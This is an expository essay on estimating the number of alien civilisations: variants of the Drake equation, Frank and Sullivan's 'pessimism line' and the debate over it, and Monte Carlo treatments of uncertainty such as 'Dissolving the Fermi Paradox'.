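Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates L from a specific danger. The physics and industry that make a society detectable may also enable it to destroy itself, as Morrison had feared at Green Bank. Alfano lists seven occasions between 1950 and 1991, including the Cuban missile crisis, when nuclear war came close. His moderate scenario assumes that the list contains half of all such incidents and that each had a 1.1% chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is then

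7 / (0.5 × 41 years) × 0.011 ≈ 0.0038

or about 0.4%. Half of all civilisations facing a constant risk of this size would last less than 184 years. The mean is longer, because a few would survive for many times that.

| Scenario | Share of incidents known | Chance of war per incident | Yearly risk | Median lifetime (years) | Mean lifetime (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 | 880 |
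| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 | 270 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.6% | 45 | 65 |

Allowing for uncertainty in the assumptions, Alfano gets a median lifetime of 161 years for the moderate scenario, with a 90% range of 11 to 2,181 years. He notes that using 161 years for L instead of a million would lower N by a factor of about 6,200. But L in the Drake equation is a mean, not a median. If the spread in his moderate scenario reflected real differences between civilisations, their mean lifetime would be about 800 years.

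Alfano acknowledges that little of this comes from data. He assumes a value for the chance that an incident leads to war, and seven incidents provide almost no evidence for correcting it. He also assumes that a nuclear war always ends detectability. If it did so half the time, the lifetimes would double. The most important assumption is that the Cold War risk continues indefinitely. In his own model, the risk since 1991 is roughly three to ten times lower. If one civilisation in a thousand escaped the danger and lasted a billion years, L would be about a million years whatever happened to the others. The analysis makes a good case that many civilisations could end early, but that alone would not make L small.

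### A searching time instead of a lifetime

Bertolami instead takes the last term, L, to be the time a civilisation spends searching for others. He replaces it with the cube root of the product of three quantities, each proportional to the search time. They represent the share of its energy a civilisation spends on the search, how finely its telescopes can examine the region around a star, and the heat its energy use adds to its planet. He concludes that a search must last at least 22 years to succeed, and that covering a hundred stars might take a few thousand years.

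This changes the meaning of L, which in Drake's equation refers to the civilisations being sought, not the searchers. The calculation also has a units error. Bertolami replaces R*, a number of stars per year, with the fraction of stars that resemble the Sun, which has no unit. N therefore comes out as a length of time instead of a plain number, and its value depends on the unit chosen. The formula gives 22 years only if time is measured in seconds, and about 700 million years if time is measured in years.

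### Counting biospheres instead

The astronomer Sara Seager avoided fc and L by asking how many planets with life a telescope survey could find. Her paper, *The search for habitable planets with biosignature gases*, calls the result a "Biosignature Drake Equation". A biosignature gas is one that living things produce in large enough amounts to be detectable from a distance. *The DRAKE mission* (2022) sets out the terms, which combine as

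N = N* × fQ × fHZ × fO × fL × fS

Here N is the number of planets in the survey with detectable signs of life, and N* is the number of stars surveyed. The other symbols are these:

- fQ is the fraction of the stars that are suitable for finding planets, for example because their brightness is steady.
- fHZ is the number of rocky habitable-zone planets per star.
- fO is the fraction of those planets that astronomers can observe, which for most methods means those that transit.
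- fL is the fraction with life, the same as Drake's fl.
- fS is the fraction of planets with life that produce a detectable gas.

Suppose a survey covers 30,000 stars, about the number within 100 light-years according to *Relative Likelihood of Success* (2018). If a fifth of the stars are steady enough, each of those has an average of 0.2 suitable planets, and one planet in a hundred transits, there are 12 planets to examine. If half of them have life (fL) and half of those with life produce a detectable gas (fS), N is 3. The equation can also be used to estimate fL from a survey's results. If signs of life were found on three of the 12 planets and fS were known to be 0.5, fL would be about 0.5.

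Seager's equation does not distinguish between bacteria and technological civilisations. She said in an interview, *The Drake Equation Revisited*, that we could not tell from a gas which had made it. The equation has no separate term for time, but time affects fS. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) calculates that life had existed on Earth for 1.3 to 1.7 billion years before the planet's oxygen became detectable from afar. Astronomers also have to show that a gas comes from life. *Prospects for detecting signs of life on exoplanets in the JWST era* predicts that the Webb telescope will at best identify candidates, leaving confirmation to later observatories.

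Wright and colleagues put time back in by writing one equation for biospheres and another for technology. The first four factors, from R* to fl, are the same in both, so dividing the second equation by the first leaves

technological sites / biospheres = ft × Lt / Lb

where ft is the fraction of biospheres that produce detectable technology (fi × fc in Drake's terms), and Lt and Lb are the average times for which technology and biospheres remain detectable. If ft is 1, Lt is 100 years and Lb is 4 billion, there are 40 million biospheres for every civilisation.

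*The Long-term Persistence Of Microbial Biospheres Introduces A Temporal Bias* (Cowing, 2026), a preprint, makes a similar argument from the Earth's history. Microbes have existed for nearly all of the history of life here and can survive on very little energy, whereas detectable technology is very recent. If other inhabited planets are similar, microbial biospheres should far outnumber civilisations at any one time. This is a hypothesis, and the durations in the preprint's main diagram are illustrative.

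Wright and colleagues had already given reasons why the ratio might instead favour technology. Technology can spread to planets without life and can outlast the biosphere that produced it. In 2022 the Solar System had one planet with an obvious biosphere but four (Earth, Venus, Mars and Jupiter) with working transmitters on or around them. This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as a law, but it depends on civilisations spreading widely or leaving very durable machines, and we know of none that has done either beyond its own planetary system.

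Even if biospheres are far more common, technology might be easier to find. Suppose astronomers could detect every biosphere within 100 light-years and every beacon within 1,000, a volume with about 300 times as many stars. If every biosphere lasted 4 billion years and produced one civilisation, beacons would have to last about 12 million years on average for astronomers to detect as many beacons as biospheres. If astronomers could detect biospheres only on the one planet in a hundred that transits, 120,000 years would be enough. But if only one biosphere in a thousand produced a civilisation, these lifetimes would rise a thousandfold, to 12 billion and 120 million years.

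## Whether others have ever existed

Since L could be anything from 100 years to 10 billion, one option is to ask a question that does not involve it. *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species in the Universe* (Frank and Sullivan, 2015), a short paper published in the journal *Astrobiology* in 2016, asks how many civilisations have ever arisen, whether or not they still exist. The astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan called this the "cosmic archaeological question".

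### Counting over all of history

A count of all the civilisations there have ever been needs neither R* nor L. It needs only the number of planets where a civilisation could have arisen and the chance that one did. Frank and Sullivan's "A-form" of the equation is therefore

A = (N* × fp × np) × (fl × fi × ft)

Here A (for "archaeology") is the expected number of civilisations that have ever arisen in some region of space, and N* is the number of stars in that region. The symbols np and ft correspond to Drake's ne and fc, except that ft requires energy-intensive technology like ours rather than the ability to send signals. The first bracket is the number of habitable-zone planets and the second is the biotechnical probability, so

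A = habitable-zone planets × biotechnical probability

Astronomers can estimate the number of planets, but nobody knows the biotechnical probability. Frank and Sullivan treated it as an unknown and calculated how small it would have to be for humanity to be the only civilisation that has ever existed.

They took 2 × 10^22 stars (a 2 followed by 22 zeros) for the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us. If practically every star has planets and the average number in the habitable zone is 0.2, there are 4 × 10^21 habitable-zone planets. A then equals 1 when the biotechnical probability is

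1 / (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^-22

or one in 4 billion trillion. Frank usually rounds this to 10^-22, or one in 10 billion trillion. The term "pessimism line" for such a threshold comes from his paper with Sullivan.

The inputs are debatable. The lowest recent estimates for Sun-like stars would halve the figure of 0.2. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, uses roughly 10^21 rocky planets where intelligence could develop, a quarter of Frank and Sullivan's number. Frank and Sullivan's count also includes planets too young to have produced a civilisation. In the other direction, Schmidt and Frank's *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018) points out that fc could exceed one if several industrial species can arise in succession on the same planet. These corrections might move the threshold by a factor of ten or so, which hardly matters when the biotechnical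 probability is uncertain by many tens of orders of magnitude.

In the early twentieth century, the leading theory was that planets form when two stars nearly collide, which would make planets extremely rare. If only one star in a billion had planets, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^-13, and it would be much easier to believe that we are alone. The discovery of planets around other stars showed that they are not that rare. But the threshold is so small mainly because there are so many stars, which astronomers knew before they discovered those planets.

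### Why two thresholds circulate

The published abstract has a much lower threshold, about 10^-24. Frank and Sullivan got it by setting A to 0.01 instead of 1, which gives 0.01 / (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^-24. At that value, if the history of the universe ran 100 times, a civilisation would appear in only about one run. The University of Rochester's press release, *Are we alone?* (2016), uses 10^-22, as does most of what Frank has written since. *The Silurian Hypothesis* gives a range of 10^-24 to 10^-22.

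To compare the two, we can turn A into a probability. We know that the Earth has a civilisation, so we consider only the other planets. If each has the same small chance of producing one, independently of the others, the chance that none ever has is e^(−A), just as e^(−N) is the chance of an empty Galaxy. The table shows the biotechnical probability for three values of A, using Frank and Sullivan's planet counts.

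| Region | Habitable-zone planets | A = 0.01 | A = 1 | A = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milky Way | 6 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^-13 | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Cluster of 300 galaxies | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-16 | 5 × 10^-14 | 1.5 × 10^-13 |
| Observable universe | 4 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^-24 | 2.5 × 10^-22 | 7.5 × 10^-22 |
| *Chance of no others, given that we exist* | | *99%* | *37%* | *5%* |

The preprint also has a row for superclusters, but its numbers are inconsistent. The row lists 9 × 10^15 planets, so the threshold at A = 1 should be about 10^-16, but the printed value is 2 × 10^-15.

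If the biotechnical probability is below the lower threshold, 2.5 × 10^-24, we can safely conclude that we are alone, because the chance of that is at least 99%. But the abstract also concludes that humanity is not the only case if the probability is any higher. At twice the threshold, A is only 0.02, and there is still a 98% chance that we are alone. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed this out in a blog post, *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials was pulled out of thin air* (2016). He supposed that Frank and Sullivan had included the factor of 0.01 to be conservative, and correctly remarked that it does the opposite. To be 95% sure that others have existed, we would need an A of at least 3, which requires a biotechnical probability 300 times the threshold in the abstract.

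The chance that others have existed rises smoothly through A = 1. It is 50% at an A of about 0.7 and 63% at 1. Baak and Snoek calculate only 42% for an expected number of 1, because they take our existence to show that there is at least one civilisation somewhere, rather than one on this particular planet. The chance of two or more civilisations is 26.4% and the chance of at least one is 63.2%, and dividing the first by the second gives 42%.

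The threshold of 10^-22 is the probability per planet at which we would have a fair chance of being alone. People also mistake it for the chance that we are alone. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reviewed Frank's 2018 book *Light of the Stars* and repeated a comparison with lightning, which has about a one in ten million chance of killing a given person in a given year. According to the review, that is a thousand trillion times more likely than our being the only civilisation in history. But if the true probability per planet were 10^-30, we would almost certainly be alone, and the threshold would still be 10^-22. A reader made much the same objection in the website's comments.

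### The argument over "Yes, There Have Been Aliens"

The calculation shows only what would follow if the biotechnical probability were above or below the threshold. Frank went further in a June 2016 essay for the *New York Times*, *Yes, There Have Been Aliens*. He wrote that other civilisations "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history", and that the pessimism needed to doubt this "borders on the irrational". His main reason was that people had previously considered a chance of one in 10 billion per planet highly pessimistic, yet even that chance, he wrote, would have produced a trillion civilisations. With the paper's own planet count, the figure would be 400 billion. The newspaper's editors chose the headline, according to Centauri Dreams, but the essay itself made the same claim.

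In a reply in *The Atlantic*, *Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real*, the journalist Ross Andersen (2016) argued that the Earth's history would look the same whether we were the only intelligent species in the universe or one of trillions. Complex cells took about two billion years to appear and, as far as we can tell, did so only once. Each such step may have been very unlikely. Andersen wrote that without some idea of how often planets produce civilisations, we cannot judge what a threshold of one in 10 billion trillion implies. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel also published a rebuttal, in *Forbes*.

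Häggström was blunter, writing that the assumption behind Frank's claim, that the true probability exceeds the threshold, "was simply pulled out of thin air". He argued that, as far as anyone knows, the probability could be 0.9, 10^-10, 10^-30 or 10^-100.

A month after the essay, Frank answered Andersen and Siegel in *Were There Aliens Before Us?*, a piece for the American broadcaster NPR. Andersen had complained that the biotechnical probability combines several enormous uncertainties into one unknown. Frank replied, correctly, that combining them hides nothing. If life, intelligence and technology each have a chance of one in a million, the biotechnical probability is 10^-18, and anyone who thinks the steps are less likely can put in smaller numbers. He called the calculation "embarrassingly trivial" because it amounts to dividing one by the number of planets.

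He conceded the main point, agreeing that he should not have used the word "irrational" and that the data support only a claim about where the threshold lies. But he still thought that "the burden falls on the hyper-pessimists". Every habitable-zone planet has given nature a chance to produce a civilisation, and in his view anyone who thinks that only one of 10 billion trillion such chances succeeded has to explain why success is so improbable.

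### Does the burden fall on pessimists?

Many attempts make success likely only if the chance per attempt isn't too small. Someone who buys a million lottery tickets will almost certainly win if one ticket in a thousand wins, but almost certainly won't if only one in a trillion does. If we don't know the odds, we can't tell from the number of tickets which result to expect. Anyone confident that others have existed must believe the biotechnical probability is above roughly 10^-21, and anyone confident that we are alone must believe it is below roughly 10^-24. Both beliefs need support, because neither is a natural starting point.

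Frank's better argument was that, historically, many people who called civilisations rare had probabilities in mind that were far above the threshold. His main example was Brandon Carter's argument about hard steps. One calculation, with ten such steps, gave a probability of 10^-20, which Carter thought small enough to make us unique in the visible universe. Frank replied that 10^-20 would still allow 100 civilisations, or 40 with the paper's planet count. He added that researchers now favour five hard steps at most, which would raise the probability to 10^-10 and the number of civilisations to a trillion.

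Carter's original paper, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), supports Frank only in part. It estimates the chance of completing every step roughly as the time available divided by the time typically needed, raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten steps and a typical time 100 times the time available, this gives (1/100)^10, or 10^-20. But Carter introduced these two inputs as "quite moderate lower bounds", so his result was a probability below 10^-20. If the typical time were 1,000 times the time available, the probability would be 10^-30 and A would be 0.000000004.

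Reducing the number of steps to five raises the probability to 10^-10 only if a step still typically takes 100 times the time available. The hard-steps argument does not require that figure, and the dates of the Earth's own transitions cannot rule out a far larger one. If a step typically took 100,000 times the time available, the probability for five steps would be 10^-25, which is below even the stricter threshold.

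Carter, who at the time favoured just one or two hard steps, wrote that even one such step would make us unique in the Galaxy if it typically took more than 10 billion times as long as the time available. Given modern planet counts, that threshold is also too low, because a chance of 10^-10 on each of 60 billion planets still gives six civilisations. So Frank was right that Carter had underestimated how small the probability must be. But Carter's argument still isn't a case for optimism, since it sets no minimum on the probability.

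According to Centauri Dreams, Frank's book also compares the threshold with Ernst Mayr's figure of one species in 50 billion. The comparison doesn't work because the threshold is a share of planets, not species.

### How easily the product falls below the threshold

The biotechnical probability could be below 10^-22 even if no single step were that improbable. If life, intelligence and technology each had a one in 100 million chance of arising, the combined probability would be 10^-24 and A would be 0.004.

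Lacki gives an example in which intelligence needs a number of independent conditions, none of them demanding, since each holds on half of all planets. With ten conditions, one planet in 1,024 has intelligent life. With 100, the probability is about 10^-30. Seventy-two are enough to bring the expected number of planets with intelligent life in the observable universe below one. Two people could therefore agree that each condition has an even chance of being met and still disagree about whether we are alone, because one counts ten conditions and the other 100.

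Such lists can also make intelligent life seem rarer than it is. Many conditions that mattered on Earth may not be necessary elsewhere, and conditions that depend on one another should not count separately. Lacki writes that intelligence could arise in many ways, and that a planet has millions of chances for one of them to occur.

The origin of life could be rare enough to put the product below the threshold on its own. Totani (2020), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, considers how the first self-copying molecule might have formed. If it was a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, it probably needed at least 40 to 100 units in a suitable order, which random reactions are very unlikely to produce. Totani argues that the expected number of times life began among the 10^22 stars of the observable universe could be negligible without contradicting our existence. This is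 because the universe as a whole probably contains more than 10^100 Sun-like stars, and life need only have started somewhere among them.

This can be estimated from assumptions in Koonin (2007), *The cosmological model of eternal inflation and the transition from chance to biological evolution in the history of life*. He assumes 10^21 habitable planets, each with 5 × 10^22 cubic centimetres of material in which RNA forms, at a rate of one new strand per cubic centimetre per second. Over 10 billion years, that makes about 1.6 × 10^61 strands. RNA has four kinds of unit, so there are 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, possible strands of 100 units. If life needed one exact sequence of that length, it would have arisen about ten times in the observable universe. If it needed one of 120 units, the expected number would be about one in 100 billion.

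Koonin regards his inputs as gross overestimates, and more realistic ones would lower both results. However, the assumption that only one sequence works is extremely strict. If any of a trillion sequences of 120 units worked, the expected number would again be about ten. In his reply to Andersen and Siegel, Frank cited simulations by Wentao Ma and collaborators suggesting that the first self-copying strands could have been short and easy to form, which would mostly remove this problem. Chemists cannot yet say who is right, and a difference of 20 units in the length of one molecule is enough to move the estimate for the origin of life across the threshold.

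Lacki describes an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Tegmark treated every order of magnitude of the probability as equally likely. Others exist in the observable universe only if the probability is between about 10^-21 and 1. If the possible values extend down to 10^-100, that interval covers only about a fifth of the range, so we are probably alone.

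The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how low the range should go. Lacki notes that physics allows probabilities as low as 10^(-10^122), where the exponent has 123 digits. With that as the lower end, the initial probability that others exist would be about 10^-122. No evidence could then change our minds, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. Lacki's own prior treats each order of magnitude of the *number of conditions* as roughly equally likely, and gives an 18% chance that others exist in the observable universe. Varying his assumptions gives anything from 1.4% to 47%. These figures make it more likely that we are alone, but not by enough to make Frank's view unreasonable. They also show that who bears the burden of proof depends largely on which prior we start from.

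### Long ago and far away

A includes civilisations that died out long ago, so it does not show whether any others exist now, as Frank and Sullivan made clear. In the Rochester press release, Sullivan imagined that the Milky Way had produced a thousand civilisations, each lasting 10,000 years. Spread over 10 billion years, they would appear about 10 million years apart. The expected number existing at a random moment would be 0.001, and all but ours would probably be extinct by now.

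Distance affects our chance of finding other civilisations as much as time does. Centauri Dreams' *Perspectives on Cosmic Archaeology* (2016) considers a biotechnical probability of 10^-18, at which we would probably be the first civilisation in our Galaxy but one of thousands in the visible universe. Frank and Sullivan's figures would then give about 4,000 civilisations among 70 billion galaxies, or one for about every 17 million galaxies. Radio searches of nearby stars would have practically no chance of finding one, however long they lasted. We could expect even one civilisation in the history of the Milky Way only if the biotechnical probability were about 70 billion times higher than the threshold for the universe.

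Frank and Sullivan had a different use in mind for a large A. If there have been hundreds or thousands of civilisations, their histories form a meaningful sample, and it makes sense to ask how long they last on average and what happens to their planets as their energy use grows. Frank wants to study this with computer models, as a guide to our own climate problems. An A of 1,000 requires a biotechnical probability of 2.5 × 10^-19. The paper treats the existence of a large sample as a condition. In the press release Frank said only that our evolution "has probably happened many times before", but the release also describes a large sample of past civilisations as already known. The models do not depend on such a sample, since researchers can simulate a planet's response to heavy energy use whether or not anyone has ever lived there.

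Searches for technology cannot put an upper limit on A by themselves, because most of the civilisations included in A could have vanished without leaving anything we could see. Finding another civilisation would show that we are not the only one. Without such a discovery, the evidence has to come from the separate factors, each of which covers only part of the product. If astronomers found that life arises on a tenth of all habitable-zone planets, pessimists could no longer argue that we are alone because life rarely begins. But A would still be below 1 if fewer than one in 400 billion billion of those living planets produced a civilisation.

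## Ranges in place of single guesses

We can know the threshold for the biotechnical probability without knowing how likely the true value is to lie below it. Most estimates of N don't address this question because they use a point estimate, a single best guess, for each factor. They usually include a warning that the result is very uncertain, but if the result is large, readers naturally conclude that other civilisations exist. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of an empty Galaxy can be high even when the expected number of civilisations is very large.

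### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord begin with an invented example in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so we should expect 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance that there are none is e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^(−44). Anyone who trusted these guesses and saw no sign of other civilisations would face a paradox.

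Suppose we know only that each factor lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average for each factor is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew the nine values at random many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), the Galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

Because the nine factors are multiplied together, small differences in them have a large effect. If all nine are 0.2, the expected number of civilisations is 51,200, but if all nine are 0.05, it is 0.2. Half of all draws give fewer than about nine civilisations, while a minority give hundreds or thousands and raise the average to 100.

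The ranges here represent our uncertainty about nine values that are the same for every star in the Galaxy. If each star instead had its own nine values, the high and low ones would average out over 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty Galaxy would again be about 10^-44.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the paper, gives a simpler example. God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but finding none should not be surprising, because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

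### Log-uniform and log-normal distributions

A uniform distribution works badly when we don't know a factor's order of magnitude. If L were equally likely to be any number of years between 100 and 10 billion, there would be a 90% chance that it was over a billion. A log-uniform distribution gives each order of magnitude the same probability instead. This range covers eight orders of magnitude, so L has a one in eight chance of being between 100 and 1,000 years, and the same chance of being between 1 billion and 10 billion. The median is a million years, and the mean is about 540 million because the largest values dominate the average.

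In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Orders of magnitude near the median are the most likely, and there is no sharp limit at either end. If the median is 1 and the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, there is a 68% chance that the value is between 0.01 and 100.

Claudio Maccone argued in 2010 that N should have a log-normal distribution. The logarithm of N is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell curve. Kipping and Lewis explain that this holds for a long enough list of factors even if we don't know the distribution of any of them. Kipping points out that Maccone's curve describes the expected number of civilisations, not the actual count. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that seven factors are too few for the theorem to work well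 when one of them, fl, is likely to be close to either zero or 1.

Glade, Ballet and Bastien wanted to give N an error bar and let it change over time. In *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, a birth rate of 0.001 civilisations a year and a lifetime of 10,000 years give an N of 10, with a typical variation of 31%. A birth rate of 0.07 a year gives an N of 700, with a variation of only 4%. These percentages assume that we know the birth rate and lifetime exactly, but our uncertainty about those two numbers is far greater than this variation.

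In *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, Forgan (2008) simulated a galaxy whose stars, planets and living things vary, instead of using averages, so that he could measure the spread in the results and compare theories of life numerically. In *Numerical Testing of The Rare Earth Hypothesis using Monte Carlo Realisation Techniques*, Forgan and Rice (2010) found that civilisations would be relatively rare if Ward and Brownlee were right about the conditions complex life needs. Simulations like these can show what a hypothesis implies, but not whether it is true.

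### Reshuffling the published guesses

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used two methods to turn our uncertainty about the Drake equation into probabilities. The first began with dozens of published estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. Nearly two-thirds were above 100. For each factor they picked one of the published values at random, so that one author's fl might go with another's L, then multiplied the seven values together and repeated the process many times.

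These artificial estimates of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below 1, and 10% were below 10^-10, low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is rough, with an error range of 0.2% to 20%, because it depends on a few very low guesses. In a popular summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg says five published values of fl lie between 10^-30 and 10^-5, and all the others between 0.001 and 1.

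Some readers objected that recombining poor guesses can only produce more poor guesses. Sandberg agreed that this would be a bad way to find the true value of N, but the purpose was to show that even the existing literature leaves a good chance that we are alone. He considers that literature too optimistic because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject.

The reshuffling also mixes factors that authors define differently, so combining one author's ne with another's fl can count the same requirement twice or leave it out. Both mistakes widen the spread of N, so the 30% is probably somewhat too high as a summary of what researchers believe.

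### The authors' own ranges

In the second method, Sandberg and his co-authors chose a distribution for each factor to represent what scientists know about it, rather than using the published guesses as the first method did. Sandberg called these inputs "at least our own garbage, not recycled garbage". All the distributions are log-uniform except the one for fl. The medians and means in the table follow from the ranges.

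| Factor | Range | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R* (stars per year) | 1 to 100 | 10 | 21 |
| fp | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ne | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| fl | calculated from the abiogenesis rate | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| fi | 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| fc | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| L (years) | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 540 million |

The range for R* is wider than necessary, since astronomers now estimate that about four stars form each year. This makes little difference, because the medians of the first three factors multiply to one suitable planet a year. Current measurements give a range of 0.4 to 2.4 if planets around all types of star are included.

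The range for fi is probably too narrow. It covers most of the published values, but Sandberg thinks the real uncertainty could be up to 100 orders of magnitude. The authors used the narrow range to keep the example simple, and put nearly all the uncertainty about biology into fl.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" calculates its range for fl from a range for λVt, the expected number of times life would start on a suitable planet. It gives λVt a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Two standard deviations on either side of the median cover 200 orders of magnitude, the paper's estimate of how uncertain λVt is.

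Most of that uncertainty is about the reaction rate, λ. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" compares it to a puzzle about proteins, long chains that must fold into a particular shape. A medium-sized protein that tried shapes at random would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured chains that do. The first living things had no such help, so the rate could be extremely low if their chemistry required a similar random search. It could be high if a short, simple molecule was enough to start life.

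With these distributions, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is below 10^-10. These are the chances before taking into account that nobody has detected another civilisation.

Point estimates would instead make an empty Galaxy seem practically impossible. The medians of the seven factors multiply to about 2,000 civilisations, which would make the chance of an empty Galaxy e^(−2,000).

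### A mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32

With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, the chance that fl lies between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 1%. Life arises on either practically every suitable planet or practically none, each with a probability of nearly half, so the prior is close to the coin toss in the blog post.

If the coin lands on common life, N is below 1 only about 10% of the time, mostly when civilisations don't last long. If it lands on rare life, N is below 1 more than 90% of the time. Averaging the two cases gives a 52% chance that N is below 1.

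The mean depends almost entirely on draws in which life is common and civilisations last for a very long time. Half of all draws have an N of 0.32 or less, so they contribute at most 0.16 to a mean of 27 million. Lumina, a software company that rebuilt the model, found that N exceeded 100 million in fewer than 2% of draws. The mean is a correct average over everything the authors consider possible, but it is a poor estimate of N for any likely galaxy.

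The paper uses the chance that N is below 1 as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. This is a shortcut for averaging e^(−N), the chance of an empty galaxy, over all the draws. Because e^(−N) is almost 1 when N is far below 1 and almost 0 when N is far above it, the shortcut is wrong only for values fairly close to 1, and in a distribution this wide few values fall there. The two methods differed by only 1% for the reshuffled guesses. In the example with nine factors, where the spread is much narrower, N is below 1 about 25% of the time and the Galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

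The figure of 10^-10 works the same way for the observable universe, which has at least ten billion galaxies. A more precise galaxy count would hardly change the result, since it would move the cut-off by about one order of magnitude in a distribution that covers more than a hundred.

### How much depends on the origin of life

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" tests whether its result depends on the choices made for the other factors. Setting them all to the most optimistic values in the literature, so that only fl remains uncertain, lowers the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to 41%, and the chance that it is below 10^-10 from 38% to 32%. The paper also reports that multiplying the median abiogenesis rate by ten billion has little effect. With the paper's ranges for all the factors, this would reduce the two chances to roughly 45% and 32%.

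Two groups have tried to reproduce the main result. Both got 48% instead of 52% for the Galaxy, and Baak and Snoek also got 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The other group, Lumina, checked the original code but could not explain the difference.

The likely reason is that both used a narrower distribution for the abiogenesis rate. Lumina reports that the middle half of its values for λVt was between 2 × 10^-15 and 4 × 10^14, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 orders of magnitude. A program would produce this spread if it treated the figure of 50 as natural-log units, because 50 of those equal 50 / 2.3, or about 22, orders of magnitude. Baak and Snoek's results fit the same spread.

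The next table shows how the two chances depend on this standard deviation. The rows for 22 and 50 are the published results, and the remaining rows are approximate calculations that use the same ranges for the other factors.

| Standard deviation of the abiogenesis rate (orders of magnitude) | N below 1 | N below 10^-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 22 | 48% | 26% |
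| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 55% | 50% |

The result for the Galaxy is fairly stable. Even with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, there is nearly a one in three chance that N is below 1. The result for the observable universe is much less stable, because N can fall below 10^-10 only if some factor is extremely small, and fl is the only factor whose assumed range goes that low.

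### The choice of distribution

The main criticism, from Baak and Snoek, is that most of the very low values of N result from the way fl was modelled. If fl had a log-uniform distribution from 0.001 to 1, like fi, the chance that N is below 1 would be about 26%. The chance that N is below 10^-10 would be zero, because the lowest values of all seven factors multiply to 10^-8.

That range covers most of the published guesses, but it would be hard to defend as a limit because it would mean being certain that life arises on at least one suitable planet in a thousand. When Lumina instead fixed fl at 16%, the chance that N is below 1 was 17%. When it gave separate log-uniform distributions to the reaction rate, the volume and the time, a version that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also describe, the chance was 84%. Lumina considers the original range for the abiogenesis rate too extreme, but agrees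 that a substantial chance of being alone remains without it.

Studies of abiogenesis alone have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) found that estimates of how common life is depend more on the choice of prior than on anything else. Kipping tested a common family of priors for the rate of abiogenesis and found that the results depended strongly on arbitrary limits to the range.

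The general shape of the distribution is easier to justify than any particular limits. Kipping and Lewis borrow their argument for it from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown compound to a row of beakers of water. We should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because it would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between the beakers were just enough to change the result. By the same reasoning, fl is probably near 0 or near 1 for similar planets. Kipping and Lewis show that a wide log-uniform prior for the ratio of births to deaths also produces peaks near 0 and 1 in the share of places that have a civilisation.

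We cannot tell from this argument how much probability belongs in each peak. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord divided it about equally when they set the median of λVt to 1. They write that it is "highly unclear" where the centre should be, and that they chose a high value to make their own case harder. Moving the median down by one standard deviation, to 10^-50, raises the chance that N is below 1 to about 84%, while moving it up to 10^50 lowers the chance to about 23%. For the observable universe, the same changes give about 77% and 10%. So 52% and 38% are best read as illustrations, and someone with different views on chemistry could reasonably get very different numbers.

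Abiogenesis need not be very rare to explain why we have heard from nobody. Spahn and Teufl ran a simulation with 100,000 random combinations of assumptions, in which life takes between a million and 10 billion years to begin on average. The simulated civilisations last between 10 and 10,000 years on average and are detectable from up to 500 light-years away. The median chance that a signal would have reached us in the past 65 years was below 42%, or below 6% if planets typically take about as long as the Earth did to produce a technological species. This chance of contact can be low even in a galaxy with many civilisations.

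### Correlated factors

The calculation also assumes that our uncertainty about one factor is independent of our uncertainty about the others. This may be wrong. For example, if we learned that chemistry produces life easily, we might also become more confident that evolution produces intelligence easily.

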